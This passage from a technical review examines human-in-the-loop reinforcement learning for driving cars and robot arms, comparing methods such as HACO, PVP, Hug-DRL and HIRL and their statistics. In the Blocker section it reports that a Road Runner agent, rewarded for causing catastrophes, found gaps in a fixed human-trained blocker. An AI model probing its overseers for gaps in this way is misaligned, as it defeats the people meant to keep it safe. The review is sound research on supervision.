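The count in step 4 makes the penalty grow for as long as the behaviour persists. With λ = 2, the penalty is about 2 for a segment the user has marked in one cycle and about 10 for one marked in five. Showing the best episodes also makes sense, since a fault in the reward is most visible in the driving that scores highest.

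Gajcin and colleagues ran their driving experiment on a simulated four-lane highway, with a reward that covered speed and collisions but not lane changes. A program standing in for the user marked every five-step segment with more than two lane changes and gave the car's sideways position as the explanation. The experiment ran for 50 cycles of 10,000 training steps each. With λ = 2, the car changed lanes about as often as one trained on a reward that penalised lane changes. With λ = 0.5 or 1, 50 cycles were not enough to achieve this. The λ = 2 setting needed 123 marked segments on average over three runs, compared with 3 in a grid world and 4 in a stock-keeping task.

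The experiment shows that marks can overrule a reward, but the test was favourable because the simulated user never missed a segment or marked one inconsistently. The researchers also chose λ by trying several values, and in the grid world the largest was not the best, so some of the hand tuning remains.

The explanation may also generalise too far. The variants keep the sideways position and randomise everything else, including the other vehicles, so the network learns that weaving is bad in any traffic. Knox and colleagues criticise a published lane-change penalty for the same reason, because it discourages a car from moving away from someone who is behaving unpredictably. A user could mark weaving only when the road is clear, but would then have to include the traffic in the explanation. The paper reports how often the car changed lanes but not whether it crashed more.

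### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose the better of two drives than to rate one. The usual method uses a reward model R that gives each clip a total score, and models the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the same function as in PPL. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 0.73. Training adjusts R to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on R. The learned reward replaces the designed one, so the potential-based guarantee does not apply. The main danger, according to Bahrpeyma, is that the policy reaches situations unlike the clips people compared and learns behaviour that R scores too highly.

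Learning a reward from comparisons suits driving style, because few people could write down a formula for assertive driving. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues present TrajHF, which adjusts a model that plans the next four seconds of driving. TrajHF is a prominent recent example of work on driving style, but it does not learn its reward from comparisons. The researchers used takeover records, sorted into classes such as "too conservative", to find the kinds of scene where style matters. They then collected 66,693 training frames of assertive human driving from such scenes, including overtaking through the opposite lane.

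For each frame, TrajHF's model proposes eight paths, and the reward for a path is minus its distance from the one the human drove. The algorithm then subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. With just two paths, at distances of 1 and 3 metres, the rewards of −1 and −3 become +1 and −1. If the model improves until its paths are 0.5 and 1 metre away, the path at 1 metre gets −1 instead of +1. TrajHF scores each path relative to the model's current performance, as COACH does, but the underlying reward stays fixed and the algorithm makes the comparison itself.

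People compared paths only to evaluate the trained models. Five annotators reviewed 199 scenes in which the original model's style had been clearly wrong. They judged the new path at least as good as the original in 75% of scenes after reinforcement learning, and in 65% after ordinary supervised training on the same data. This difference is hard to interpret because the measure counts ties as successes, so an unchanged model could score 100%. On ordinary scenes, reinforcement learning reduced the average distance from the human's path from 1.04 to 0.91, whereas supervised training raised it to 1.23. Li, Ren and colleagues did not report how often the more assertive model would have collided.

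They mention an earlier lane-changing system whose reward model learned from pairs of trajectory segments. In 2026, Ren, Zeng and colleagues trained a scoring network on takeovers, while Müller and Kudenko learned a potential function from a vision-language model's comparisons of trajectories. Müller and Kudenko claim that their construction preserves the best policy. If so, it could help a car learn sooner but could not give it a different driving style, because that would require changing which policy is best.

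### Giving PVP the environment reward

PVP normally learns only from the supervisor's corrections, but Peng and colleagues also tested a version that received the simulator's own reward.

| Simulator | Version | Steps driven by the human | Test success | Test crashes per drive | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | PVP | 14,600 | 0.857 | 0.898 | not reported |
| MetaDrive | PVP with reward | 12,800 | 0.755 | 0.767 | not reported |
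| CARLA | PVP | 6,600 | 0.73 | not reported | 0.92 |
| CARLA | PVP with reward | 4,400 | 0.467 | not reported | 0.793 |

Success fell in both simulators. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what the supervisors wanted. That is plausible if the reward would fail Knox and colleagues' test, but the scale of the reward could also be responsible. In MetaDrive, a car that covers a metre per step earns a discounted return of about 100 with γ = 0.99, while PVP's labels are +1 and −1. If the researchers added the reward at full size, the Bellman term would pull the value of the human's action towards 100 while the label pulled it towards 1. The labels would then have little effect compared with the difference in return between driving fast and driving slowly. A smaller weight on the reward might have helped, but the paper doesn't report trying one.

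In CARLA, the version with the reward also learned from a third fewer steps of human driving, which could account for some of the drop.

The fall in MetaDrive crashes from 0.898 to 0.767 is weak evidence that the collision penalty worked, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.15 between runs of ordinary PVP. The car with the reward also earned a lower return, 319 compared with 354, so it probably drove a shorter distance. Per point of return, it crashed only about 5% less often.

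The paper gives no standard deviations for the versions with the reward, so each was probably run only once. The drops in success are two and a half to three times the standard deviation of ordinary PVP, so chance is unlikely to explain both, though those standard deviations are rough because they come from so few runs.

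## Errors, delay and workload of the supervisor, and learned substitutes

A car that learns from a person's corrections also learns that person's habits and mistakes. Cars trained with HACO learned to drive slowly and hesitantly from supervisors who kept braking to rescue them.

### Habits that the car inherits

A car can learn to drive slowly from supervisors who don't drive slowly themselves. A supervisor takes over when something is going wrong, so the records of their driving come mostly from emergencies. Suppose a driver brakes 5% of the time in ordinary driving and 70% of the time during takeovers. A car that learns from the takeovers is trained on data in which the driver is usually braking, so it may brake where the same person would have kept going.

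The test scores fit this explanation. HACO and SAC reached their destinations about equally often, but SAC's average return was 387 and HACO's was 349. The reward increases with speed as well as progress, so slower driving probably accounts for some of the gap. The human expert, who finished 98% of drives, scored 358. The standard deviation of SAC's returns across runs was 35, so the comparison is only suggestive.

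The frequency and length of takeovers also matter. When Li and colleagues asked for rare, long takeovers instead of frequent, short ones, HACO's success rate roughly halved and the car had about 1.7 times as many collisions per point of return. One possible reason is that a takeover gives the most information at its start, when the car is in a state it reached by its own mistake. A hundred takeovers of ten steps cover ten times as many of these mistakes as ten takeovers of a hundred steps, which are closer to ordinary demonstrations. Another possible reason is that the car receives the takeover cost less often when takeovers are rare.

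### Late corrections

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation, and Saunders and colleagues slowed the game down to allow for this. Researchers cannot slow down real traffic in the same way, and a car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.

A late takeover also attaches the correction to the wrong step. The driving simulator used for a 40-participant study in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) ran at 20 steps per second, so a half-second delay is ten steps. If the algorithm penalises the first overridden step, the mistake that led to the takeover is ten steps earlier. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, the Bellman equation passes 60% of the penalty back to that mistake, but 77% to whatever the car did five steps before the takeover, which may already have been the right correction. Li and colleagues suspected a similar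 effect when a constant takeover penalty taught their car to stay where it was.

A supervisor can also hand back control by accident. In this simulator, the supervisor didn't have to press a button to take over or hand back control. A takeover began when the person turned the wheel by more than five degrees and ended once the wheel had stopped moving for 0.2 seconds, so holding the wheel steady through a long bend could end it.

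### Deciding how much to trust a correction

The method in this study, Hug-DRL, builds on TD3 and trains the car to steer past slower vehicles and pedestrians on a two-lane road. On overridden steps the policy does two things at once. It tries to raise the critic's value for its own action, and it tries to reduce the squared distance between its own action and the human's. A weight ω determines how much the second aim counts. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, an earlier report of the same study, define it as

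ω = λᵏ · {max[exp(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n)), 1] − 1}

where k is the number of the training episode and λ is slightly below 1, so that human guidance counts for less as training goes on. If the critic values the human's action 0.5 above the car's, the part in curly brackets is 0.65. If the gap is 2, it is 6.4. If the critic values the car's action more highly, the weight is 0 and the policy ignores the correction.

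This should filter out clumsy steering, but it relies on the critic's estimates, which may be wrong about exactly the actions that the supervisor keeps preventing. In the skid on the bend, the supervisor never lets the car hold course, so no experience corrects the critic's estimate for that action. If that estimate is 20 and the estimate for braking is its true value of 8, the weight is 0 and the car learns nothing from the supervisor's braking. If the estimate for holding course is 0, the bracket comes to about 2,980. The exponential makes the method very sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

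In the first experiment, ten licensed drivers trained cars with Hug-DRL and with two older methods, Intervention Aided RL and HIRL, both rebuilt on TD3. The drivers did not know which method they were using. Hug-DRL earned the highest average reward during training (−0.65), followed by HIRL (−0.81) and Intervention Aided RL (−0.95). Without human guidance, the average was −1.14.

The trained policies then drove in five new scenarios. Hug-DRL completed every drive, unguided TD3 84.6%, HIRL 76.9% and Intervention Aided RL 65.3%, so both older guided methods did worse than no guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that bad human actions had disrupted the learning. The percentages fit 26 test drives per method, which would put the worst guided policy only five drives behind the unguided one. That gap is too small to establish that guidance made the policies worse, but the results do show that guidance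 during training does not always produce a better driver.

In a further experiment, 15 people spent 10 episodes correcting a car that could already drive, then left it to continue alone for 20 more. While they were helping, all three methods scored between 1.02 and 1.06. Afterwards, Hug-DRL averaged 0.92, Intervention Aided RL 0.76 and HIRL 0.19. HIRL's critic had learned to rate the human's actions higher, but its policy does not copy those actions and stayed near its old behaviour.

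### Practice, and time off

The study also compared intermittent with continuous supervision, and supervisors with and without practice on the simulator. Ten licensed drivers who had practised supervised Hug-DRL in both modes. In the intermittent mode they watched 30 episodes in every 100, with the screens off for the rest, and in the continuous mode they watched all 500. Ten other people, five of them without a driving licence, supervised continuously with no practice.

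| Supervisors | Mode | Steps overridden | Average reward, unguided episodes | Average reward, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | continuous | 25.0% | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Practised | intermittent | 14.9% | −0.42 | not reported |
| Unpractised | continuous | not reported | −0.49 | −0.48 |

Practised supervisors probably trained the car better than unpractised ones, though even unpractised supervisors were clearly better than none. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method has no particular requirements for proficiency, because the difference between the two groups' averages (−0.21 and −0.48) was not significant (p = 0.11). That conclusion is too strong, since the p-value comes from a test that ranked both groups together with a third, unguided group and corrected for several comparisons. An ordinary t-test on the published averages and standard deviations (0.14 and 0.17) gives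 a p-value of about 0.001.

It is harder to say why they did so, because the practised group all had licences and had already spent several sessions training cars, so the comparison mixes three kinds of experience. Unpractised supervisors with and without a licence did not differ significantly, but with five people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

The case for intermittent supervision is better. The cars ended up at about the same level in both modes, and the gap in the table between −0.26 and −0.42 may partly reflect when the unguided episodes took place. In the paper's example of a continuous session, the person did most of the correcting in the first half, so the unguided episodes came late, when the car was already competent. With intermittent supervision, they were spread over the whole of training. Alternatively, the supervisors may have improved,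 since the same ten people supervised intermittently first and had another half hour of practice before the continuous session.

In the 2021 report by Wu and colleagues, ten participants rated their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.7 for continuous supervision and 1.9 for intermittent, and all ten found the intermittent mode easier. If both shares in the table refer to all training steps, participants drove for about half of their time on duty in the intermittent mode, compared with a quarter in the continuous mode. Their driving therefore fell proportionately less than their time on duty, and most of the relief apparently came from not having to watch.

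These experiments provide little evidence about tired supervisors. At 20 steps per second and about 93 steps per episode, 500 episodes take less than 40 minutes. Li and colleagues' sessions lasted nearly an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. A safety driver's shift is much longer, and neither team measured whether people made more mistakes towards the end of a session.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

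*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* tested the effect of bad supervision. Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the demonstrated actions with random ones, retrained three methods, and ran each trained policy 50 times in each of six scenarios. They measured how far the car drove before finishing or crashing. This distance hardly changed for PHIL-TD3, fell by an average of 2.1% for Intervention Aided RL, and rose by 3.6% for HIRL.

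PHIL-TD3 limits the effect of bad demonstrations by seldom replaying them. It adds exp(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n)) to the priority of each human step, where a_h is the human's action and a_n is the car's own. This term is 7.4 when the critic's estimate for the human's action is 2 higher than for the car's, and 0.14 when it is 2 lower. Wu and colleagues credit this mechanism for PHIL-TD3's advantage over Intervention Aided RL, which clones every human action alike.

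That may be right, but worse guidance is unlikely to have made HIRL's car better, so its 3.6% gain is probably noise, and a 2.1% loss could be noise too. The scores also had little room to change, because with good guidance all three methods already averaged more than 19 of the 21 metres in the left-turn scenarios.

Random actions also do less damage than consistent mistakes. Suppose the right steering command is 0.6, and a third of the demonstrations are random commands that average 0. A policy that minimises its squared distance from all of them outputs ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4, which is too weak but in the right direction. If the supervisor instead brakes in every awkward situation, the errors do not cancel, and more data only reinforces the braking. HACO's slow cars are an example of this consistent error, which the experiment with random actions does not test for.

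### Checking the supervisor's action

Another way to deal with an unreliable supervisor is to compare their action with an alternative. Huang, Sheng and Chen introduced a method that does this in 2024, called physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF). The alternative comes from a physics-based driver, a set of formulas from traffic research that calculate an action from quantities such as the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. During a takeover, the program estimates the value of both actions and carries out the physics-based one if the human's looks worse. Huang and colleagues claim that the learned policy will do at least as well as the physics-based driver, however bad the human feedback becomes.

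Such a guarantee can rest on a standard argument. Let Q_p(s, a) be the return from taking action a once in state s and leaving the rest of the drive to the physics-based driver. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped van, and the physics-based driver would brake, which has a Q_p of 7. The program brakes if a tired supervisor swerves late, with a Q_p of 3, but changes lane if an alert supervisor does so smoothly, with a Q_p of 9. If every action the program chooses has at least as high a Q_p as the physics-based driver's action, the return from the whole drive is at least as high as the physics-based driver would get alone.

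This assumes that the program's value estimates are exact. If each estimate can be wrong by up to e, the program may choose an action that is worse by 2e at every step, and the loss over a whole drive can reach 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 20, which could easily exceed the benefit of the human's help. The argument also covers only actions taken while the physics-based driver is running. The guarantee holds without that driver only if the car's own policy has learned to reproduce those actions. The guaranteed minimum performance also depends on the physics-based driver's skill, and its formulas for keeping a safe gap do not slow the car down in case a child runs out from behind the van.

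Another weakness of human guidance is that a car trained only on corrections may never become better than its supervisor. C-HAC, the extension of PVP by Li, Wang and colleagues, addresses this by training two policies, one on human guidance and one on a designed reward. It uses its distributions of possible returns to decide which policy should drive. The reward-trained policy gets control only when those distributions indicate with enough confidence that it will do better.

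Suppose the self-taught policy's return has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, and the human-guided policy's return has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If the two returns are independent and normally distributed, the self-taught policy does better with probability 0.66. With a threshold of 0.9, the human-guided policy stays in control. If both standard deviations fall to 1, the probability rises to 0.92 and the self-taught policy takes control, even though the means are unchanged.

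The rule is cautious about giving control to the self-taught policy where outcomes vary a lot, as they might in heavy traffic. But a distribution of returns describes how much outcomes vary, not how little the network has learned about a situation. In an unfamiliar situation, a network can predict a narrow distribution around the wrong mean, and the rule would then give control to the self-taught policy when that policy has the least experience to go on.

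iDDQN (interactive double deep Q-network; Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) checks human overrides after they happen. Its learning update combines the human's action with the car's. Separately, the program simulates the path the car would have followed without the intervention and compares it with what happened. On the bend, this would show whether the car was about to brake by itself, in which case the override was unnecessary, or to hold course and crash.

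The simulated path can be wrong because it runs through states the car did not reach. A prediction a few steps ahead on a straight road may be accurate, but in a skid small errors grow quickly, and there are few real skids to learn from because the supervisor has prevented them. Ren, Zeng and colleagues face the same problem when they generate alternatives to takeovers from production cars.

### The cost of training a substitute

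All these methods still need a person to watch the car. In HIRL, a classifier called the Blocker eventually takes over from the person, and Saunders and colleagues worked out how long the person has to watch before this is possible:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Here an observation is one state with its proposed action, and a catastrophe is an action that the person blocks. The Blocker needs examples of both safe and catastrophic actions, but catastrophes are rare, so the time needed to collect enough of them determines how long the person must supervise. In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe, collecting 120 catastrophes works out to 4.4 hours.

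The middle figure was that low only because the agent was a beginner and kept attempting the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent that good, the calculation for even this simple rule would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

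The same problem arises with a car that already drives fairly well. If it needs a human to intervene once every 1,000 km and averages 50 km/h, each example takes 20 hours of watching, and 120 examples take 2,400 hours. That would still be far too few examples, since dangerous situations on the road vary much more than those in Pong.

Saunders and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the supervisor's workload. The classifier could learn from fewer examples, or the person could watch only when the agent is near danger or somewhere new. Watching only at those times needs a program that recognises new dangers without fail, which is nearly as hard to build as a solution to the original problem. The agent could also seek out catastrophes to provide examples sooner, though a car would have to do this in a simulator. An agent that learns faster reaches every part of the task sooner, but it also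 stops making the mistakes that the Blocker needs to learn from.

### When the learner outgrows the Blocker

HIRL's Blocker is a network that estimates, from the screen image and the proposed action, whether the person would have blocked that action. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe and accepted some false alarms. These did the agent no harm in Pong. On a road, a Blocker with many false alarms might block all overtaking and produce another overcautious car.

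The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including agents with different networks, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in many ways, and the game's scoring gave the agent an incentive to cause it. An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent had reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker failed to stop the fatal actions. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

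Errors in the human labels were partly to blame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. A few labelling errors, harmless in themselves, had left gaps in the Blocker that the agent eventually found. An agent that gains from getting past its supervisor will keep trying new actions until one works, and a fixed Blocker does not learn from its failures. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back from time to time to label new situations, which adds to the hours of work.

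### Substitutes that act

The Blocker learned only when to intervene, and in Pong a person had specified the replacement action in advance. The substitute that Wu and colleagues built for PHIL-TD3 is a network that learns to copy the supervisor's actions as they arrive, much as in DAgger, and then supplies actions of its own. It does not learn when to take over, so the researchers have to write rules for that.

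The substitute teacher was meant to drive only roughly correctly, since real supervisors are not experts either, but it drove quite well. Driving alone, it averaged 20.7 of the 21 metres in the left turn, while PHIL-TD3 covered the full distance. In congested traffic with added vehicles, it averaged 75 of 80 metres and PHIL-TD3 averaged 77. The PHIL-TD3 car could therefore match its substitute teacher and probably do slightly better.

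This network replaced the person in all the training comparisons between PHIL-TD3 and the other methods, including the one with random actions. It made the comparisons fair because every method got help under the same conditions. But it also removed late reactions, fatigue and changes of mind, so the results show how the methods respond to consistent help.

UniIntervene++, the robot-arm system whose scheduler is penalized for each use of a helper, learns both when to intervene and which of two helpers to use. One helper steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration. The other, CodePolicy, is a program that estimates where the objects are and builds a plan from simple movements, such as opening the gripper. If the gripper closes without grasping the object, CodePolicy can reopen it and try again, whereas AutoSERL, an earlier system that follows a single demonstration, continued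 along its path without the object.

Lin and colleagues compared the method with AutoSERL and two other systems on five tasks. HIL-SERL relies on a person for all corrections, and UniIntervene, the method's predecessor, uses a recovery policy that stays fixed during training.

| System | Average success | Training steps controlled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
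| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene++ shifted help from the person to automatic helpers without reducing the total. Interventions, including those by the automatic helpers, took up 56% of training steps, slightly more than the person's did with HIL-SERL. Most of the arm's skill seems to have come from CodePolicy. Without it, success fell to zero on the two tasks that Lin and colleagues tested. Without the demonstration helper, success was about 50%. Choosing between the controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler.

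The scheduler gave the arm's learned policy more control as the policy improved. On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. A fixed substitute such as the Blocker cannot adjust in this way.

The equivalent of CodePolicy for a car would be a program that can already rescue it from most situations. Such a program might handle a drift towards the verge, but one that could handle every emergency would leave little for the car to learn. The 0.8% figure also includes only the steps on which a person controlled the arm. Somebody still had to be ready to override it, and in the driving study with intermittent supervision, people seem to have found time away from the screen restful.

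## Do corrections hold on roads and in traffic not seen in training?

A supervisor, human or automatic, can only correct what happens during training. Afterwards the car drives alone, in situations that nobody corrected. Researchers call all of these "unseen", but the word covers at least five kinds of novelty:

- A new map from the same generator, which rearranges familiar bends and junctions.
- Different traffic on a familiar road.
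- A new town, where street layout, lane widths and junctions all change together.
- Disturbed controls, so that the car does not quite do what the policy commands.
- A hazard that no supervisor ever corrected. For example, the supervisor has steered the car round traffic cones, and now a pedestrian steps out.

Most of the evidence concerns new maps.

### New maps

In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues trained cars on 50 generated scenes and tested them, without a supervisor, on 50 others. Every scene had moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles in random places. Peng and colleagues divided their scenes in the same way, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* also tested its cars on separate scenes.

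Two more papers used this kind of test. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) kept HACO's penalty for takeovers and added one for accelerating or braking so hard that it disturbs the vehicles behind. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combined human takeovers with a safety program. Its system, RAIL, calculates a risk score from signs that the car is leaving its planned curve, will soon hit something, or has abnormal laser readings. When the score is high, the program blends the policy's action with a safer one, such as braking harder.

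| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Collisions in training | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning an hour of driving | none | 36,000 | none | 0.01 |
| SAC, trained on a reward | 1,000,000 | none | 2,760 | 0.82 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,300 | 30 | 0.83 |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 7,800 | 30 | 0.85 |
| RAIL, with its safety program | 30,000 | not reported | 29 | 0.85 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.857 |
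| PPL | 10,000 | 2,900 | no total given | 0.76 |

Cloning did very badly, although the person whose hour of driving it copied almost always reached the destination. This is the most reliable result in the table, because three other teams that cloned human driving got scores between 0 and 0.07. HACO's supervisor drove less than a quarter as many steps, but in situations that the car had got itself into, and HACO also learned from the car's own driving. The new maps may have little to do with cloning's failure, however, because small errors build up over a drive and would probably make the car fail on its training maps too.

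Cars trained with PPL came much closer to matching their supervisor when it was a trained network instead of a person. Human supervisors finished 95% of drives, and the cars they trained finished 76%. The network finished 83%, and its cars finished 80% after only 6,000 steps. One likely reason is that the network chose its actions from the same sensor readings as the car, whereas a person reacts to a picture on a screen and may react differently to the same picture.

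### Cheaper training or better generalisation?

HACO and SAC did almost equally well on new maps, but the human supervisor let HACO reach that performance with about one thirty-third of the driving and one ninetieth of the collisions. Huang and colleagues put the training time at about 42 hours for the methods that learn from a reward and 65 minutes for HAIM-DRL, which needed a person at the wheel throughout.

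To show that corrections generalise better than rewards, we would need to compare how much each method's success rate falls between its training maps and new ones. Suppose that HACO scored 0.95 on its training maps and SAC scored 0.84. Although their test scores are similar, HACO would have dropped by 12 points and SAC by 2. The main comparisons in these papers don't report success rates on the training maps without a supervisor, so we can't calculate this drop for any of the methods.

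Even the tie between HACO and SAC is uncertain. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.18 over five runs for SAC and 0.04 over three runs for HACO, so the difference between their mean success rates has a standard error of about 0.08. HACO could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than SAC. The SAC figures in the PVP paper are reused from Li and colleagues, so they add no new evidence.

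The new maps are also less different from the training maps than they might seem. The car receives only laser distances, its own speed and heading, and directions towards the destination, so a roundabout on a test map produces much the same readings as one on a training map. Traffic also starts in random places on every training drive, so the car has already had to cope with constant small changes. A high score on new maps shows that the car has not simply memorised 50 routes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the car would handle a kind of situation it has never met.

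### Why HACO scored 0.83 in one study and 0.11 in another

The scores vary a great deal from study to study. HACO is the best example, because four papers report training it on MetaDrive with their own supervisors.

| Study that introduced | Supervisor's controls | Training steps | Share driven by the supervisor | HACO's success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | wheel | 30,000 | 28% | 0.83 |
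| HAIM-DRL | wheel | 30,000 | not reported | 0.83 |
| PVP | wheel | 40,000 | 53% | 0.355 |
| PVP | keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 0.139 |
| PVP | gamepad | 40,000 | 71% | 0.0 |
| PPL | gamepad | 10,000 | 63% | 0.11 |
| PPL | none (a network supervised) | 10,000 | 26% | 0.36 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the differences in score to the controls. People using a gamepad tend to push the stick all the way, which produces extreme steering and acceleration. HACO puts no limit on the value it gives to a human action, so it keeps reinforcing these extremes. A keyboard changes the steering in small increments and a wheel changes it more gradually still, which fits the order of the three scores. This explanation doesn't show why the score with the wheel was 0.355 in this study and 0.83 in the two others.

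The amount of training cannot explain this either, since the PVP study trained HACO for 10,000 more steps than the original study did, but it may partly explain the low scores in the PPL study. Unfamiliarity with the method is also an unlikely cause, because Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou co-wrote the HACO, PVP and PPL papers, and the PVP study used HACO's published code.

Supervisors' habits seem a better explanation. HACO's drop to 0.40 with rare, long takeovers comes close to the 0.355 in the PVP study. The supervisor there drove for 53% of the steps, nearly twice the share in the original. But the PVP study does not report how long takeovers lasted, and the high share may be a result of the failure, since a car that learns badly needs more takeovers. In the PPL study, every method let the supervisor take or return control only once every ten steps, so HACO's takeovers lasted at least a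 second, even when a touch of the wheel would have been enough.

Huang and colleagues matched the original 0.83 in a different laboratory, so it was probably not a fluke. They used a similar set-up, with the same kind of controls, the same number of steps and a single experienced driver. HACO apparently works well under those conditions and badly under some others, and nobody has established which condition matters.

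These differences also affect which method looks best. Intervention weighted regression (IWR), a form of cloning that gives extra weight to takeover steps, scored 0.64 in Li and colleagues' comparison, well below HACO. In the PVP study, IWR scored 0.465, more than three times HACO's score with the same keyboard. But PVP beat HACO with all three kinds of controls and under both kinds of supervisor in the PPL study. That ranking looks reliable, although PVP's score fell from 0.857 to 0.46 when it had a quarter of the training steps.

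For every earlier method on MetaDrive, the RAIL paper by Wasif and colleagues gives the same averages as Huang and colleagues, even though it describes all the methods as trained with five random seeds. Its comparison therefore does not add another measurement of HACO. RAIL's success rate of 0.85 is no higher than HAIM-DRL's.

### Few supervisors and the best checkpoint

One person supervised each of Li and colleagues' experiments, and one driver with seven years' experience supervised HAIM-DRL. Repeating the training with the same person shows how much the results vary by chance, but not how they would differ with someone who brakes later or dislikes overtaking. The PVP and PPL studies each recruited five people, but all were students with a driving licence and experience of video games.

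Scores also depend on which checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) researchers report. Peng and colleagues tested every checkpoint and reported the best one, and Huang and colleagues averaged maximum values. Both methods make the scores too high. If a policy has a true success rate of 0.75 at every checkpoint, and researchers test 20 checkpoints on 50 drives each, the standard error of each test is 0.06. The best of the 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the reported score would be about 0.86.

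The bias need not favour one method over another, as long as all methods have the same number of checkpoints and test drives. But the test maps are not fully held out, because they were used to choose the policy. Wasif and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing RAIL's checkpoint on a separate validation set.

### A new town

In CARLA, Li and colleagues trained HACO and PPO in Town 1 and tested both in Town 2. Both succeeded on 35% of drives, but HACO had trained for 8,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving, compared with 500,000 for PPO. HACO also averaged fewer safety violations in the tests, 11.8 compared with 80.8.

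As on the new maps, HACO achieved similar success with much less training, but here it was also much safer. Its success rate was still poor, perhaps because the car had learned to drive in Town 1 but could not cope with Town 2, or because it had never learned to drive very well. Li and colleagues do not report its success rate in Town 1. In the PVP study, HACO reached 0.40 there after three times as many steps, which suggests that changing towns reduced its success only a little. But HACO's scores differ so much between studies that this comparison is weak evidence.

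The test was also easier than a real change of town in that the car's input was a simplified overhead view, so it did not have to deal with unfamiliar buildings, shadows or road surfaces. The cloned policy in the original CARLA benchmark, which used camera images, completed less than half as many drives in the second town as in the first.

That drop is a reason for caution about PVP's success rate of 0.73 in CARLA. Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on random routes in Town 1, so the car had probably practised on many of the same streets. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, they trained it in two scenes and tested it in a third. PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes, with 1,200 steps of human driving, while an algorithm trained on a reward needed 15 times as many steps for a similar result. A single test scene can show that success in a new place is possible, but not how often to expect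 it.

Wasif and colleagues report success rates of 0.41 for RAIL, 0.38 for HAIM-DRL and 0.35 for HACO in CARLA, each after 8,000 steps. RAIL had slightly more safety violations than the other two. The paper gives no measure of variation for these scores. If each came from 100 drives, the standard error would be about 0.05, too large to tell the three methods apart.

### Different traffic and noisy controls

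Wu and colleagues tested policies trained on a left turn and a stretch of congested motorway, running each one 50 times with more vehicles of more types. In separate tests, they kept the usual traffic and added random noise to the policy's commands, with a standard deviation of 5% of the control range. The table gives the average distance in metres the car travelled before it finished or crashed. The full distance was 21 metres for the left turn and 80 for the motorway.

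| Driver | Left turn, as trained | Left turn, noise | Left turn, new traffic | Motorway, as trained | Motorway, noise | Motorway, new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHIL-TD3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Intervention Aided RL | 20.4 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| HIRL | 20.9 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| The supervising network | 20.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 75.2 |

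PHIL-TD3 did best in five of the six columns. The substitute network, not a person, had supervised all of this training.

Average distance makes failures look rarer than they are, because a car that crashes near the end still scores well. In the left turn with new traffic, Intervention Aided RL covered 19.5 of 21 metres, or 93%, which sounds like a small loss. But its distances had a standard deviation of 3.0 metres. If m is the average shortfall and s the standard deviation, the share of drives that fell short must be at least

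m² / (m² + s²)

With m = 1.5 and s = 3.0, this is 0.2, so at least a fifth of the drives failed. PHIL-TD3's distances in the same test varied by only 0.02 metres, so all 50 of its drives must have succeeded. On the motorway with new traffic, the same calculation gives at least three failures in 50 for both methods. Intervention Aided RL's first place in one column is therefore little evidence that it was safer there.

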